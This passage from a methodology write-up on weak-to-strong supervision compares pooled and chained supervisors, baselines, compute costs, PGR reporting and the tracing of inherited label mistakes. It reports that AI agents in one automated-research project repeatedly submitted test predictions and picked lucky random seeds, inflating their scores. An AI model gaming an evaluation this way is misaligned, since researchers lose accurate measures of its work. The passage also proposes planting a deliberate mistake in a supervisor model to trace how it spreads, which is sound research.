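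The other way is to train several versions of B on A's labels, with different random seeds or from different model families, and combine their labels to train C. This can cancel new mistakes that differ between versions, but not the mistakes that all versions inherit from A. It also multiplies the compute needed for every step.

### Which versions to compare

A fair test requires deciding which models may train on ground-truth labels, because that choice changes the makeup of both the pool and the chain.

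If only the weakest model, A, may train on ground-truth labels, the pool can combine several copies of A, or combine A with two intermediate models, B and C, that each learned from A's labels. The main baseline is then to train the strong model directly on A's labels. Training it directly on C's labels as a separate baseline would be pointless, because C must first learn from a weaker model, which already makes the process a chain.

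If A, B and C may all train on ground truth, the pool combines the three of them, and direct transfer from C becomes the baseline to beat. The chain's B and C should then train on the same correct labels too, in addition to the labels from the model before them. Otherwise the pool has better-informed models. These are the versions to run in this case:

| Version | What D learns from | Compare it with |
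|---|---|---|
| Direct from the weakest | A's labels | Every other version |
| Direct from the strongest | C's labels | Direct from the weakest |
| Equal pool | Average of A's, B's and C's labels | Direct from the strongest |
| Weighted pool | Weighted average of their labels | Equal pool, direct from the strongest |
| Raw chain | Labels from the chain's C | Direct from the strongest |
| Filtered direct | C's labels most likely to be correct | Direct from the strongest |
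| Filtered chain | The same, with filtering at every step | Filtered direct, raw chain |
| Pool inside a chain | Combined labels, with pooling at every step | Weighted pool, raw chain |
| Tuned single supervisor | C's labels, with the best training method available | Best pool, best chain |
| Ground truth | Correct labels | Gives the ceiling |

The comparison should include filtered direct transfer, because otherwise gains from filtering could be attributed to chaining. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess experiment, filtering by trust scores contributed more than chaining. For the weighted pool, the experimenter can set the weights from measured accuracy or let the student learn them during training, as Jeon and colleagues did. The experimenter should run the ground truth version twice, once on random questions and once on the questions the filter kept, because the choice of questions can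 change the ceiling.

### A well-tuned single supervisor

The need for a tuned baseline became clear in 2026, when Wen, Qiu and colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They had nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train Qwen3-4B-Base on labels from the much weaker Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

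The supervisor and the student were the same in both cases, so all of the difference came from the training method and the effort put into finding it. A pool that raises PGR from 0.2 with plain direct transfer to 0.4 might therefore still do worse than a single supervisor with a better method.

Some of the agents' methods are simple enough to use as a baseline. In one, the student trains for two passes on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident in, then for three passes on all the labels at half the learning rate. This reached a PGR of 0.68. Another method reached 0.93, but it trains 16 copies of the student and combines their predictions, so it is not a fair baseline for a pool or chain that produces one student.

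These scores may overstate how well the methods work on new data. The agents could submit predictions on the test questions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, and some used this to pick lucky random seeds. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers' check on other tasks is more informative. According to Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best had 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding.

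The researchers also tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It added half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method with a PGR of 0.78. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, then combines the label with the strong model's answer before training, in effect pooling the supervisor with the student. On the production data, the untrained model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect better prompting would have drawn out stronger preferences, but they did not test this.

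A comparison of pools and chains should give every version the same number of tuning trials. The experimenter should choose settings on a validation set and use the test set only once, at the end.

### What to hold fixed

The count of correct labels should include every use of them. An experimenter may need them to train the supervisors, and also to set a pool's weights, train a filter, choose a threshold or tune a method. If the filtered chain uses 10,000 correct labels for its first supervisor and 50,000 for its filters, each of the other versions should have 60,000 available for any purpose.

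The number of unlabeled questions is harder to equalize. Suppose 150,000 are available. A chain that uses new questions at every step trains B, C and D on 50,000 each, while a pool could use all 150,000 for D. Training D on the same 50,000 questions in every version shows which method produces better labels. To see which method makes better use of the data, researchers can let each one use the 150,000 in its own way. The two comparisons may have different winners, so both are worth running.

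Pools and chains cost more computation than direct transfer, but about the same as each other. As a rule of thumb, training a model on a text takes three times as much computation as running the model on it once, and both costs are proportional to the model's size. Suppose A, B, C and D have 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, every model trains on the same amount of text, and every supervisor labels that amount. If running a one-billion-parameter model over the text costs 1 unit, the totals are as follows:

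| Method | Training | Labelling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from A | 22.5 | 0.5 | 23 |
| Direct from C | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| Pool of A, B and C | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| Chain through B and C | 36 | 5 | 41 |

Direct transfer from A could train D nearly twice as much before using as much compute as the pool or the chain. The pool is faster than the chain in practice because A, B and C can train at the same time, while the models in a chain must train one after another.

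All versions also need the same stopping rule, such as a fixed number of passes. The rule must not use the test questions, because that would favour chains, which apply the rule at every step.

Finally, each version needs several complete runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 0.5 points after eight runs of each. A one-point difference would then be just large enough to distinguish from chance. A complete run of a chain starts again from A, because repeating only the last step would leave out the variation that comes from B and C.

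### Naming the PGR baseline

Suppose A, B and C score 60%, 70% and 80%, the ceiling is 90%, and a student trained on all three scores 82%. Its PGR depends on which score stands for the supervisor:

| Baseline | Supervisor score | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.73 |
| B | 70% | 0.60 |
| C | 80% | 0.20 |
| Average of the three PGRs | | 0.51 |
| Majority vote with independent errors | 78.8% | 0.29 |

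A report that gave only "PGR 0.73" would omit that the student beat the best supervisor by just two points. The raw scores, along with the untrained student's score, should therefore appear beside the PGR. C is the right baseline for deciding whether the pool was worth building, and A is the right one for a chain in which only A had correct labels. In either case, all versions in one comparison should use the same baseline.

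A strong baseline also makes PGR noisier. A one-point change in the student's score changes PGR by 0.03 with A as the baseline and by 0.10 with C.

Measuring PGR from the accuracy of the pool's own labels can reward a bad pool. If one pool's labels are 80% accurate and its student scores 82%, PGR is 0.2. If another pool's labels are 70% accurate and its student scores 80%, PGR is 0.5, even though the student is worse. Li and Cai prove more generally that, when the student is a projection, an experimenter can always maximize its improvement over the pool's labels by giving all the weight to one supervisor. Mixing supervisors cancels some of the errors that the student would have filtered out, which leaves it less to improve on.

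Li and Cai also show that beating the pool's labels, beating the best single supervisor and matching a student trained on ground truth can each happen without the others.

### Measuring inherited and shared mistakes

Final scores show which method won but not why. With a correctly labelled test set, the experimenter can also record:

- the accuracy of every model and of every pool's combined labels
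- h and g, the shares of mistakes repeated and added, at each step of a chain
- the average correlation between supervisors' errors, and the number of independent votes they are worth
- the questions that every supervisor gets wrong, and the answers they give
- the model in which each of the final student's mistakes first appeared

Questions that every supervisor gets wrong can reveal a bias that reweighting the supervisors cannot remove. In Kohli's panel, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of the wrong answers on those questions were "contradiction", which was the correct answer to only 16.5% of all the questions. An experimenter who finds such a pattern can look for a supervisor without that bias instead of adding more that share it.

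Tracing mistakes through a chain shows which step to improve. In the earlier example, A is wrong on 40% of questions, and each student repeats 70% of its supervisor's mistakes and gets wrong 5% of the questions its supervisor labels correctly. D is therefore wrong on 21.3% of questions. If a model's chance of repeating a mistake does not depend on where the mistake began, 13.7 of those percentage points began with A, 1.5 with B, 2.4 with C and 3.7 with D. Better labels from A would help this chain far more than better training of C.

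D would get some of these questions wrong whatever it was trained on, and a copy of D trained on ground truth helps to identify them. When D and its supervisor give the same wrong answer but the copy is right, D probably learned the mistake from its supervisor. If the copy is also wrong, the supervisor may not have caused the mistake. Son and colleagues' overlap measure lacks this control, so it can't distinguish copied mistakes from mistakes on questions that are hard for both models.

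A planted mistake, like the shortened lists in *ErrOPD*, gives the clearest evidence because the experimenter knows where it came from. One could train A to make a recognizable mistake that B, C and D don't make on their own, then count how often it appears in D after direct transfer, after pooling and after a chain. Planting the mistake in both A and B would show how often it reaches D through pooling when two of the three supervisors share it. The count should include randomly sampled answers as well as each model's most likely answer.
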